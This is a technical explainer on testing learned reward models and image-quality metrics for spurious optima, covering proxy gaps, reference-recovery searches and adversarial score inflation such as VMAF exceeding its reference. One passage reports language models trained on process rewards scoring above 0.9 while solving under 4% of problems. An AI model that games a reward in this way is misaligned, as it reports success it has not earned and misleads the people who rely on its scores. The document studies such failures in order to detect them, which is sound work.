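# How to detect spurious optima in learned reward models

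## Proxy scores and the ways their optima can be false

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives outputs numerical scores meant to represent their quality. Developers of large language models usually train one on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Engineers who work on image compression and restoration use scores similarly. A formula predicts how good a picture will look to a viewer, and software adjusts the picture, or the program that produces it, to improve the formula's value. Both scores are proxy objectives, which are measurable quantities that people optimise in place of what they actually want, the true objective. A spurious optimum is an output that a search for a high proxy score settles on even though it is bad by the true objective.

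Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true objective and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy, where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an output. They call the difference $r^* - \tilde r$ the proxy gap, and they call a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs. The ranking definition is more useful for testing, because adding ten points to every proxy score changes the gap everywhere without changing which outputs a search prefers. Even one pair of outputs in the wrong order, however, can do real damage if the search reaches it.

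### Scores with a reference and scores without one

A full-reference metric compares an output with a known good version of it. The simplest is the mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between the pixels of two images. A no-reference metric computes a score from the output alone. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, write $D(x,y)$ for a full-reference measure, where $x$ is the reference image, $y$ is the image under test, and a lower value means better predicted quality. For such a distance, $D(x,x)$ is the best possible value, so a tester knows in advance where a search should end. A tester without a reference doesn't know this. Maximising a no-reference score is also a non-convex problem in very many dimensions, and *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation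 in Diffusion Latents* (2024) notes that the choice of starting image therefore limits the final result.

A reward model for language is closer to a no-reference metric. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Its training data are pairs in which a person or another model preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. The standard way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns that share into $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training then minimises

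$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The predicted probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 3 and 1 imply that the first response wins about 88% of the time, and so do scores of 103 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to all scores for a prompt leaves every comparison probability unchanged. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses a favourable case, with enough annotated comparisons, and even there the estimate converges to the real reward only up to an additive constant. So a reward of 7.2 means nothing by itself, and the loss defines no top score that a perfect answer would reach.

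### Bad ties, bad winners, stalls and harmless ties

Suppose a tester has one output known to be good, and a search for a high score returns a different one. What went wrong, if anything, depends on how the two outputs' scores compare.

In a bad tie, a good output and a plainly bad one both get the best score the metric can produce, and the search returns the bad one. Because the score doesn't distinguish them, searching longer doesn't help, and whether the search finds the good one depends on where it started.

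A bad output that scores strictly better than the good one is a bad winner. A stronger search then makes the result worse, because it moves away from the good output more reliably. A distance that is never negative and is zero at the reference rules out bad winners. A reward model has no such bound, and neither do a few image metrics. For example, according to Ding and colleagues, the metric VIF (visual information fidelity) can handle a "distorted" image that looks better than its reference.

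A stall is a different failure, in which the search stops at an output that scores worse than the reference because no small change improves the score. The metric ranks the two correctly, but the scores of the outputs between them block the search. Starting from another point or taking larger steps may get the search past them.

A tie in score is harmless, not spurious, when the tied inputs are equally good. Two photographs of the same lawn can differ in nearly every pixel and look equally good, so a metric should score them alike. Scoring them very differently is a known defect. *Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows a grass texture, a JPEG-compressed copy of it, and a fresh sample of the same grass. Eight popular measures rate the compressed copy above the fresh sample, but human raters disagree.

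Published results do not always distinguish stalls from ties. Ding and colleagues optimised 17 image metrics from poor starting images and found that many did not lead back to the reference. They described the end points as "either local, or global but non-unique", meaning stalls or ties. Comparing each final score with the reference's own score would show which most of them were, though a search stopped too early looks just like a stall.

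The word "settles" in the definition also makes a spurious optimum depend partly on the search, because one method may quickly find a defect that another never reaches. Wang and colleagues describe optimisation as moving outputs into regions that the proxy's training data covered thinly, and different optimisers reach different regions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising a language model system (updating its weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompts). It uses a small example with a finite list of outputs to show that the location of a scoring defect changes which behaviour each method favours.

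### A tie that arises from pooling

The gradient magnitude similarity deviation, or GMSD, shows how a bad tie can get into a carefully designed metric. Xue, Mou and colleagues (2013) built it in two steps. The first computes the gradient magnitude at each pixel, which is roughly how sharply brightness changes there, for the reference ($m_r$) and for the distorted image ($m_d$), and compares them:

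$$\mathrm{GMS}(i) = \frac{2\,m_r(i)\,m_d(i) + c}{m_r(i)^2 + m_d(i)^2 + c}.$$

The value is 1 where the gradients agree and lower where they differ. The small constant $c$ keeps the fraction stable. The second step pools this map by taking its standard deviation, and a lower result means better predicted quality.

Ding and colleagues point out that when the score is the standard deviation of a similarity map, a large but constant local distortion receives the best possible score. In a map of four pixels, an image that matches the reference at three and has slight damage at the fourth might give (1, 1, 1, 0.8). The mean is 0.95 and the squared deviations from it sum to 0.03, so the standard deviation is √(0.03/4), or about 0.087. A second image with heavy damage everywhere might give (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a standard deviation of zero, the same as a perfect copy. Averaging the values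 would have ranked the two images correctly, with scores of 0.95 and 0.5.

An image can come quite close to producing the second map. Where $c$ is negligible, shrinking every gradient to about 27% of its original size gives a similarity of 0.5, so a strong, even loss of contrast nearly produces that map. In flat regions $c$ dominates and the similarity moves back towards 1, so the tie is not exact for most photographs. The gradient step also creates a tie, because a uniform change of brightness that clips no pixels leaves all gradients unchanged. The map is then 1 everywhere, and the score is again zero.

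Xue and colleagues had a good reason to pool this way, because damage to real images is usually uneven and the spread of the map tracked human ratings better than the mean did. On the image database CSIQ, they report a rank correlation with human judgements of 0.957 for the standard deviation and 0.929 for the mean. On the larger TID2008, the figures are 0.891 and 0.848. Their results for contrast changes in TID2008 do hint at the trouble, since the correlation there drops to 0.466 with the standard deviation, against 0.663 with the mean. But those are 100 images out of 1,700, so they barely affect the overall correlation. Xue and colleagues also expected GMSD to be easier to optimise than the widely used structural similarity index (SSIM), and recommended it as an objective for compression and restoration, where a bad tie matters most.

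### What an injective mapping guarantees

Many full-reference metrics map both images to another representation and measure a distance there, so that $D(x,y) = d(f(x), f(y))$. Suppose $d$ is zero only for equal arguments. If $f$ is injective, meaning it never maps two different inputs to the same output, then $D(x,y) = 0$ implies $f(x) = f(y)$ and therefore $x = y$. The reference is then the only global minimum, so no other image can tie with it. If $f$ is many-to-one, every image with the same representation as the reference also scores zero, and such an image is not guaranteed to look good.

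Ding and colleagues, who gave the grass example, used this argument to design a metric called DISTS. It starts from a neural network for object recognition. Because the network discards information at every layer, they added the input image itself to the representation as a "zeroth" layer, so two images with equal representations must have equal pixels. The distance must also be zero only when the representations are equal, a condition that the pooling in GMSD fails. DISTS compares each pair of feature maps by two terms. The structure term reaches its maximum only when the difference between the two maps has zero variance, so that they differ at most by a constant. The texture term reaches its maximum only when their averages agree, which removes the constant. With some weight on both terms at the zeroth layer, only the reference scores a perfect zero. The fresh sample of grass then scores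 close to zero, but not exactly zero.

In this literature, "surjective" is often misused to mean many-to-one. A surjective mapping reaches every point of its target space. For example, the mapping that leaves each image unchanged is surjective, but it produces no ties because it is also injective. Ties occur when a mapping is not injective, meaning that it sends different inputs to the same output.

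A unique best point can still be hard to reach. For example, $f$ might map each position $\theta$ between 0° and 300° to the point at that angle on a circle of radius 1. This mapping is injective because no two positions share a point. If the reference is the point at 0°, the straight-line distance to it grows to 2 at 180° and then shrinks to 1 at 300°, where the range ends. A search that starts at 200° and moves in small steps that always reduce the distance will stall at 300°, even though the mapping is injective and the distance has a unique global minimum at 0°.

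SSIM has the same difficulty. *A Convex Similarity Index for Sparse Recovery of Missing Image Samples* (2017) describes it as non-convex and multi-modal, though the problem may be confined to part of the space. *Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging* (2020) states that one minus SSIM is quasiconvex on a half-space, roughly the images that are not negatively correlated with the reference, as a photographic negative would be. Quasiconvex means that the images scoring better than any given level form a convex set, so there are no separate valleys. On the other side of the boundary the measure is quasiconcave, and descent has no such guarantee. Mean squared error avoids the problem because it is convex with a single minimum, but it agrees poorly with human perception. These properties therefore give optimization a clear end point but reveal little about how well a metric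 ranks all other images.

### Why a reward model has no unique best answer

The language model inside a reward model seems to keep different texts distinct. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that for standard transformer language models, with parameters initialised at random and trained by gradient descent, different texts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. They ran billions of collision tests on six models and found no collisions. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and they acknowledge that quantisation, which rounds the numbers, can create collisions.

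A reward model loses information at its last step, where it reduces thousands of numbers to one score. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token responses, but a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so some responses to any prompt must share a score. Wang and colleagues give the case that matters in practice, where a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score.

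Exact ties are perhaps the lesser problem. In exact arithmetic, a typical reward model could give every text a different score, so one text (up to some maximum length) would be the unique best, but that text could still be bad. A unique optimum is useful in an image metric because the tester has placed the zero at an image known to be good, and a reward model has no such anchor. Most prompts also have many good answers, so harmless ties and near-ties are desirable. Testers can instead compare scores with that of a reference answer, a response to the same prompt that people accept as good. A bad response that scores higher than the reference is a bad winner, and testers can find one without knowing the best possible answer.

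### Why test-set accuracy misses them

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by counting how often it scores the preferred response higher on a fixed set of pairs. This measures average accuracy on ordinary outputs, so it can miss rare errors that a search for the highest score would find. Suppose one response in 100,000 has a defect that gives it a far higher score than it deserves. A test set of 3,000 pairs contains 6,000 responses, and the chance that none has the defect is about 94%. If one does, accuracy falls by at most a thirtieth of a percentage point. A search that draws 100,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 63% chance of drawing a defective response, and it will select one if it does.

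In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs predicts the result of optimising it. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 base model, flipping a different fraction of the preference labels for each, and treated each in turn as the true objective, with the other nine as proxies. For every pair of models, they measured how much of the attainable improvement in the true objective remained when they optimised the proxy instead. This had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.753 for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and 0.610 for PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that updates the model's weights. Proxies of similar accuracy led to quite different results. Under PPO, which optimises more aggressively, accuracy predicted best when the preferred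 responses in the test pairs ranked near the top under the true objective. This fits the idea that agreement matters most on the kinds of responses that optimisation ends up producing. The correlations probably overstate how well accuracy predicts results, since the ten models share a base and therefore blind spots, and a defect common to all of them would not register as an error.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found something similar with a widely used benchmark. The benchmark's score gives a rough signal for weak reward models, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good results after PPO training.

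*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n, but the proof assumes perfect accuracy under every possible distribution of pairs, which no finite test set can establish. In practice, the gap between reward and correctness can be wide. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained language models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, using rewards from process reward models, which score the steps of a piece of reasoning. The language models reached rewards above 0.9, near the maximum, with fewer than 4% of their answers correct.

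## Recovering a known image from noise to test a metric

With most full-reference metrics, no image can score better than the reference, so a tester can check whether optimising the score turns a bad image into the reference. In this reference recovery test, the tester fixes a good image $x$, picks a bad image $y_0$, and runs an optimiser that changes the pixels of $y_0$ until its score against $x$ stops improving. The score is the optimiser's only information about $x$. If the final image looks like $x$, the metric passes for that starting image. If it looks bad, the tester has to find out why.

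In symbols, the search looks for

$$y^* = \arg\min_y D(x,y).$$

For the mean squared error the answer is obviously $y^* = x$. Most other metrics have no such solution on paper, so the tester computes the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel and repeats the step

$$y_{k+1} = y_k - \eta\,\nabla_y D(x,y_k),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It is sensible to clip the pixel values to the range 0 to 255 after each step, so that the search can't use brightnesses that no screen can show. The test trains no network. The pixels themselves are the variables, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 of them.

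### Choosing the start, the step size and the end

The search usually starts from either white noise or a heavily compressed JPEG copy of the reference. Noise contains no information about the reference, so whatever the final image gets right must have come from the metric. A JPEG copy already has the main shapes and roughly the right brightness in each area, so a search using a metric that ignores brightness can still end with the brightness about right. A pass from noise is therefore more convincing than a pass from a JPEG copy. A failure is more convincing from the JPEG copy, because the search has made a usable picture worse, as restoration software might.

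A search can also start from the output of the kind of software that the metric is meant to improve. *Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (2020) describes searches that start from the output of ESRGAN, a network that enlarges images, and never let the squared error rise above its starting value. This limit does not rule out the reference, which has zero error. The images that did best under one metric were not always best under the others, and they looked different from one another, so at least some of the searches did not reach the reference.

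Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, give optimiser settings that a tester could begin with. They optimised only the brightness channel, starting from uniform noise between 0 and 255, and used Adam with learning rates from 0.1 to 1, depending on the metric. Adam rescales each pixel's step by a running average of its recent gradients, so a step is seldom much larger than the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, a pixel that starts 100 grey levels from its target needs about 1,000 steps, so a run of 200 steps would fail regardless of the metric.

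The stopping rule can change the result just as much. VIF, the information-based metric that can rate an image above its reference, gives two identical images a score of 1. Kuznetsov and colleagues first stopped their search when VIF at its finest scale reached 1, but parts of the image were still plain noise. When they let the search continue until the score stopped growing, the obvious noise disappeared and the score reached about 1.6. It is safer to stop when the score has barely changed over several hundred steps, and to save the whole curve of scores.

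One successful start is enough to show that the search can reach the reference. Concluding that it can't takes more starts, because if one start in five would succeed, ten independent starts still have about an 11% chance of all failing. Ten noise images are also similar starting points, since they have nearly the same brightness statistics and lie at nearly the same distance from the reference. A mix of some noise, a JPEG copy, a blurred copy and a flat grey image is probably better.

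### What 17 metrics recovered

Ding and colleagues tested 17 metrics from four families by trying to recover a known image with each one, starting both from white Gaussian noise and from a JPEG copy of the image.

| Family | Metrics tested | Named as recovering the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Error visibility (errors in pixels or transformed pixels) | MAD, PAMSE, NLPD | PAMSE, NLPD |
| Structural similarity | MS-SSIM, CW-SSIM, FSIM, SFF, GMSD, VSI, MCSD | MS-SSIM |
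| Information theory | IFC, VIF | none |
| Neural networks | GTI-CNN, DeepIQA, PieAPP, LPIPS, DISTS | DISTS |

All 17 searches substantially improved their own score from both starts, so the optimiser worked. Searches using four of the metrics recovered the reference, though how quickly could depend on the starting image. MS-SSIM applies the structural similarity index at several image scales. PAMSE is a perceptually adjusted squared error, and NLPD imitates early vision by subtracting local brightness and normalising local contrast.

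Many of the other metrics produced an image that looked worse than the starting image, often with artifacts peculiar to the metric. Ding and colleagues give DeepIQA and PieAPP, both neural networks trained on human judgements, as examples when starting from a JPEG-compressed image. PieAPP predicts such judgements well. On TID2013, a database of 3,000 distorted images with human ratings, Ding and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.876 for PieAPP, against 0.830 for DISTS, 0.800 for NLPD and 0.786 for MS-SSIM. The last three all recovered the reference. A database tests a metric only on the distortions its makers thought of, but an optimiser can produce others.

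Ding and colleagues suggest that the failing metrics map images many-to-one into a smaller space and lose information that matters to viewers. Their main example is GTI-CNN, which passes an image through four stages of filtering, subsampling and rectification (which sets negative values to zero), and which its designers trained to ignore small geometric changes. The explanation is plausible, and it fits their observation that the many-to-one metrics recovered more structure when the search started from the JPEG copy than from noise. This would happen if the search left alone whatever the metric can't detect. But a search that gets stuck easily would also do better when it starts closer to the original. They report no final scores for the recovered images, and they don't give the step size, stopping rule or number of restarts in their description of the test, so we can't tell from the pictures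 alone whether the metric or the search is at fault.

They then used the results to screen metrics for a larger experiment, in which they trained image-processing networks on the metrics. They dropped seven of the 17, some for poor recovery and others for resembling another metric. The screening was loose, since only three of the ten they kept (MS-SSIM, NLPD and DISTS) are among the four they name as recovering the reference.

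#### The earlier test of DISTS

Ding and colleagues had already run a smaller version of the test when they introduced DISTS, to show why a metric needs an injective mapping. They used each of four metrics to recover a reference image, starting from a low-quality JPEG copy and from noise. GTI-CNN and GMSD failed badly from noise. LPIPS, which compares images using the internal features of an object-recognition network called VGG, recovered most of the structure and detail but left visible artifacts. DISTS recovered the reference from both starting points.

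The comparison between LPIPS and DISTS is the interesting one because both use VGG, but it doesn't quite isolate injectivity. DISTS adds the raw pixels to the representation, but it also compares the features by a different formula and replaces VGG's max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. If a block contains 9, 4, 2 and 1, max pooling passes on only the 9, so raising the 4 to 8 changes nothing in later layers, and the gradient for the three smaller values is zero. *E-LPIPS* (2019), which presents a more robust variant of LPIPS, attributes both harder optimisation and blind spots to max pooling. DISTS instead takes the square root of a weighted average of squares, so every value in the block affects the result.

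The artifacts under LPIPS could appear because the metric omits the raw pixels, which lets a different image score as well as the original, or because the search ran short of useful gradients. Adding only the raw pixels to LPIPS would have tested injectivity more cleanly. Comparing the recovered image's score with the original's would have taken even less compute.

### Diagnosing a failure from the score gap

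After a failed recovery, the tester compares the final image's score, $D(x,y^*)$, with the reference's score against itself, $D(x,x)$. If the two are nearly equal, a bad image ties with the reference, so the metric's global optimum is not unique. If the final image scores clearly worse, the search either stalled at a local optimum or stopped too early.

A two-pixel image can show how a wrong image gets the same score as the reference. Suppose a metric compares only average brightness, so that $D(x,y) = (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2$, and the reference is (10, 30). A start of (50, 10) has an average of 30 and a score of 100. The gradient is the same for both pixels, so they darken together until the image is (40, 0). Its average is then 20 and its score is 0, the same as the reference's, although the bright and dark pixels are swapped relative to the reference. A start of (0, 0) ends at (20, 20),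 which also scores 0. A start of (12, 26), which is already close to the reference as a JPEG copy would be, ends at (13, 27) and looks almost right. This resemblance comes from the starting image and not from the metric, because the optimization never changes the difference between the two pixels.

A search can stall at the wrong image even when only the reference scores zero. For example, let $t$ be the error in a single pixel and let the metric be $D = 3t^4 - 20t^3 + 36t^2$, which is zero only at $t = 0$. Its slope, $12t(t-2)(t-3)$, is also zero at $t = 2$ and $t = 3$. A search that starts at $t = 4$, with a score of 64, moves down to $t = 3$ and stays there with a score of 27. A search that starts at $t = 1$, with a score of 19, reaches $t = 0$. With small steps, every search that starts below 2 reaches the reference, and every search that starts above 2 ends at 3.

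Stopping the search too early can leave a similar gap even when the metric has none of these faults. For example, if gradient descent minimizes $D = t^2$ from $t = 10$ with a step size of 0.01, each step multiplies the error $t$ by 0.98. The score is still 13.3 after 50 steps but is below one millionth after 500. Too large a step size also prevents convergence. At 1.1, the error changes sign and grows by a fifth at every step.

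Restarts tell these last two apart. The tester first restarts from $y^*$ with a fresh optimiser and several step sizes. An unfinished search will resume its descent, while a stalled one will stay at 27 however long it runs. The tester then restarts from different images. If some of these runs reach the reference's score and others level off well short of it, the metric has local optima. If all of them are still improving when they end, the runs were too short. It also helps to restart from the reference plus a little noise, because a search that returns to the reference shows that the gradients work at least near the target. Plateaus, where the score hardly changes over a wide region, are harder to diagnose because a slow search looks exactly like a stalled one. Only much longer runs or larger steps can separate them.

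*Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (2024) introduces a metric called LatentLPIPS, which works on the compressed representation inside an image generator, where 16,384 numbers stand for a 512-pixel colour image. When the search tried to reproduce a single known image, the score stayed high and the decoded picture had wavy, patchy artifacts. Identical representations would have scored zero, so the search had not found an equally good solution. Applying random changes, including changes of brightness, saturation and contrast, made the search converge faster and better. Because this also changed the objective, we can't tell from the improvement whether the original search had stalled or was merely slow.

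As in the earlier circle example, a search using a published metric can stall even though the metric has a unique zero. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues, 2025) defines a distance called the IEM, which compares how an ideal noise-removal program errs around each of two images, and proves that it is zero only for identical images. But in a two-dimensional example whose data form two clusters, points in one cluster are closer under the IEM to points in the other than to points in between, so a search that starts in the wrong cluster can stall there.

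#### How close is nearly equal?

Metrics have arbitrary scales, so a gap of 0.01 may be large for one and trivial for another. Scoring a third image, such as a high-quality compressed copy that looks identical to the reference, helps show how much a gap matters. Suppose the starting noise scores 0.60, the compressed copy scores 0.03 and the recovered image scores 0.01. If the recovered image looks bad, the metric has wrongly ranked it above a nearly perfect copy, even if its score doesn't exactly match the reference's.

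Injectivity doesn't rule out such near-ties. In DISTS, Ding and colleagues kept the weights on the raw-pixel layer at 0.02 or more to ensure a unique minimum. Suppose an image matched the reference except in the structure of one colour channel, where its similarity was 0.9 instead of 1. That difference could add as little as 0.002 to the distance. An optimiser that can reach the reference will eventually remove even this error. Restoration software usually can't reach the reference, because its input has lost information, so it may return the near-tie instead.

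Ohayon and colleagues changed the test so that the search could not recover the reference. They added noise to an image until its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a rescaled squared error, fell to 10 decibels, a typical error of about 81 grey levels out of 255. They then minimised each metric while holding the PSNR fixed, so the search could rearrange the error but not reduce it. Minimising DISTS gave unrealistic images with noticeable artifacts, even though DISTS recovers the reference in the ordinary test. Minimising the IEM gave clean images that kept the structure of the reference. Other metrics produced artifacts even at 25 decibels, a typical error of only about 14 grey levels. The evidence is a set of example pictures from the designers of the metric that did best, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Still, the DISTS result is a good reason not to treat recovery of the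 reference as proof that a metric ranks imperfect images sensibly.

### What the test assumes

The recovery test needs an image that everyone accepts as good before the search begins, and the metric must take that image as an input. This is easy to arrange in image processing, where researchers usually start with a clean photograph and damage it themselves. With a no-reference metric, there is no specific image for the search to recover.

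The test also needs a known best score, which can differ from the metric's nominal maximum. VMAF, a widely used video metric that also failed to recover images satisfactorily, nominally runs to 100, but Kuznetsov and colleagues found that two identical still images score about 97.4 because the software sets the motion part of the score to zero. A tester who assumed 100 would think a perfect recovery had fallen 2.6 points short, so computing $D(x,x)$ is better than looking it up. The diagnosis also works as described only if the reference's score is the best possible one. With VIF, a final image can score higher than the reference, and the tester then has to work out whether the image is really better or only scores better.

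The metric's gradients must also be usable. If a metric rounds its intermediate values, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a search that uses it would never leave the starting image. Milder problems are common. For example, when Ding and colleagues used FSIM and VSI to train networks, they had to cap the size of the gradients and reduce the step size before training would converge. Getting gradients at all often means rewriting a metric in a machine-learning library, which can introduce errors. Ding and colleagues checked their versions of ten metrics against the published correlations with human ratings, and the figures agreed to within about 0.02. This suggests that their versions are accurate on average for ordinary images, but it is weak evidence about the unusual images that a search may reach.

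Finally, someone must be able to judge the result at a glance. Most failures here, such as noise, ringing and false colours, are obvious beside the reference. The judgement must be based on appearance, because a pixel-by-pixel check would wrongly reject a harmless near-tie, such as a fresh sample of the same grass.

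## Starting from the reference and searching for higher scores

A search that starts from noise may never come near a slightly altered copy of the reference, even if that copy scores higher than the reference. In a complementary test, the tester starts from the good reference image $x$, lets an optimiser change it by a limited amount, and checks whether the score rises above the one $x$ gets when compared with itself.

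Write $S(x,y)$ for a score where higher is better, $\delta$ for the change, and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change allowed. The search looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} S(x,\,x+\delta),$$

and the usual method repeats the projected gradient update

$$\delta \leftarrow P_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\,\nabla_\delta S(x,\,x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step takes $\delta$ outside the bound, the projection $P_\varepsilon$ moves it back to the nearest point inside.

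The result depends on how the tester measures the size of a change. Under a maximum-change bound, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, so the projection clips each pixel separately. With a bound of 2 grey levels, a change of 2.3 becomes 2. A Euclidean bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its projection shrinks the whole pattern by one factor. In an image of 10,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 2 levels and changing 100 pixels by 20 levels both have a Euclidean length of 200. The Euclidean bound therefore lets the optimiser concentrate its changes in a few places, where people may notice them. Its advantage is that it sets a minimum PSNR. For $N$ pixels,

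$$\varepsilon = 255\sqrt{N}\cdot 10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20},$$

so a limit of 40 dB allows a typical change of about 2.55 grey levels, and 30 dB allows about 8. With either bound, it's worth rounding the final pixels to whole numbers and scoring the image again, since an ordinary image file can't store a change of a third of a grey level.

### VMAF scores above the reference

Kuznetsov and colleagues ran this search on VMAF, the video metric that gives two identical still images a score of about 97.4. VMAF combines VIF at four image scales, a motion term, and ADM, which uses wavelets to measure lost detail. The researchers turned off the clipping of final scores to the range 0 to 100. With clipping on, the score could have risen only from about 97.4 to 100, where its gradient would have vanished.

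Changing pixels by at most one grey level produced average gains of up to about 10 points, with similar results for frames from two video collections and for a set of photographs. High-quality images normally score 85 to 95, and realistic enhancement adds 4 to 6 points. One image reached 112.5 with a maximum change of 2 levels, about 15 points above the score of an identical copy. Another reached 134.1 under a Euclidean bound that kept its PSNR at 40 dB or above. That bound allowed more squared error, because a maximum change of 2 levels keeps the PSNR above 42 dB, so the two examples don't show that the Euclidean bound is more dangerous.

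The changes looked like noise but followed the picture's edges. Brighter pixels received larger changes on average, which fits sharpening that makes bright areas brighter and dark areas darker. At a PSNR of 30 to 35 dB, the search raised VMAF considerably more than CLAHE and unsharp masking, two standard ways of increasing local contrast or sharpness. But by about 30 dB, the Euclidean search had left noticeable artifacts, which Kuznetsov and colleagues attribute to ADM's insensitivity to that kind of damage.

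Judging by their example, the picture looks almost unchanged at 40 dB, so this isn't a spurious optimum in the strict sense. Only the gain in score is false. That gain can still do harm. If the two effects roughly add, an encoder could gain 15 VMAF points from an invisible pattern, lose 10 to visible damage, and end up with a higher score for a worse picture.

Their recovery test from noise produced a much clearer failure. When they stopped the search at a VMAF score of 100, the image was very poor, yet it outscored a perfect copy. When they let the search run until the score stopped growing, VMAF reached 304.93 and the image improved noticeably, though it still differed from the reference. VMAF therefore ranked the two recovered images in the right order but placed both above the original. ADM is probably the main cause, since optimising it by itself recovered almost nothing of the reference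 and filled the image with wavelet-like patterns. VMAF also failed when the search started from a compressed copy, adding artifacts without restoring the lost detail.

Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that their results don't make VMAF a bad metric, because any model of human judgement is valid only within a limited range and their search may have left it. This is a fair defence of VMAF for monitoring ordinary video. It is much weaker when VMAF is the training objective, because nothing in the objective keeps the optimiser within that range. They themselves warn that a network trained on VMAF alone may learn to produce such artifacts.

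### When a higher score is deserved

An altered image can look better than its original, so a useful metric for enhancement must be able to score it higher. In *Image Information and Visual Quality*, Sheikh and Bovik describe VIF as the information a viewer could extract from the test image divided by the information in the reference. An identical copy scores 1. Stretching the contrast without adding noise raises the score above 1 because it strengthens the signal relative to the noise in the viewer's visual system. In their example, a contrast-enhanced picture scores 1.10, a blurred one 0.07 and a JPEG copy 0.10.

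A simplified calculation shows where this leads. For a single image component with a signal-to-noise ratio of $s$, multiplying the contrast by $g$ gives

$$\mathrm{VIF} = \frac{\log(1+g^2 s)}{\log(1+s)}.$$

With $s = 100$, doubling the contrast gives a score of about 1.30, and quadrupling it gives about 1.60. The formula has no peak, so a search can keep raising the score by stretching the contrast until pixels reach pure black or white. Sheikh and Bovik concede that people see quality fall beyond some enhancement factor, but they attribute this to the limits of displays and numerical precision rather than to human perception. Someone optimising pictures for a screen still has to count the screen's limits as part of the true objective.

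Ding and colleagues found that networks trained on VIF over-enhanced local contrast, which significantly reduced quality in most of their experiments. They suspect the cause is VIF's normalisation, which uses only the reference's statistics. The denominator of the simplified formula likewise doesn't depend on $g$. They suggest including the test image's statistics as well. As far as they know, no existing full-reference metric both rewards good enhancement and penalises too much of it.

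In a related experiment, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, trained small networks to alter a picture before JPEG compression so that the compressed result would score higher. They showed 531 volunteers some of the pairs, with and without the alteration. VIF was higher for the altered version in 76.3% of cases, but people chose that version only 1.3% of the time. For LPIPS the figures were 90.0% and 32.2%, and for DISTS 73.8% and 22.4%. The experiment shows that a higher VIF score can accompany a picture that almost everyone likes less, but it isn't evidence about scores above the reference, because neither picture in a pair was the original. PSNR and SSIM were the best at detecting the manipulation, so a tester can check them for warning signs before recruiting viewers.

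To check whether a gain in score reflects a real improvement, a tester can show people $x$ and $x+\delta$ side by side, unlabelled and in random order. If they prefer the altered image, the metric was right. If they can't tell the two apart, the higher score doesn't reflect a visible improvement, and if they prefer the original, the search has found a worse image that scores higher. The comparison is worth repeating at several bounds, since a little added contrast may help where a lot of it hurts.

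### Comparing images that a model treats as equal

The upward search can't find a higher score if the metric peaks at the reference, as SSIM does. Such a metric can still give a badly damaged image the same score as a nearly perfect one. Vision researchers have developed three tests for this kind of disagreement between a model and human observers.

| Test | What stays fixed | What the search varies | What observers decide |
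|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum differentiation | One model's score for a damaged image | The image, to make a rival model's score as high or as low as possible | Which of the two resulting images looks better |
| Eigen-distortions | The reference image | The direction of a small change, to find the most and least noticeable according to the model | Which looks more distorted, the original or the changed copy |
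| Model metamers | A network's internal responses to a natural image at one stage | The pixels of an image that starts as noise | Which kind of object the image shows |

#### Maximum differentiation

*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) begins with two models of perceived contrast. One uses the difference in brightness between a patch and its background, and the other divides that difference by the background's brightness. A patch of brightness 20 on a background of 10 and a patch of 110 on a background of 100 both have a difference of 10, but the relative contrast is 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. If people see far more contrast in the first, the difference model must be wrong. A pair with the same relative contrast but different brightness differences tests the relative model.

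For images, the search has to move through pixel space without changing the score of the fixed model, $A$. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the gradients of the two models' scores, the search removes from $G_B$ the part that would change $A$:

$$G = G_B - \frac{G_B^{\top} G_A}{G_A^{\top} G_A}\,G_A.$$

It takes a step along $G$ or against it, then a small correction along $A$'s gradient to restore the original score, and repeats.

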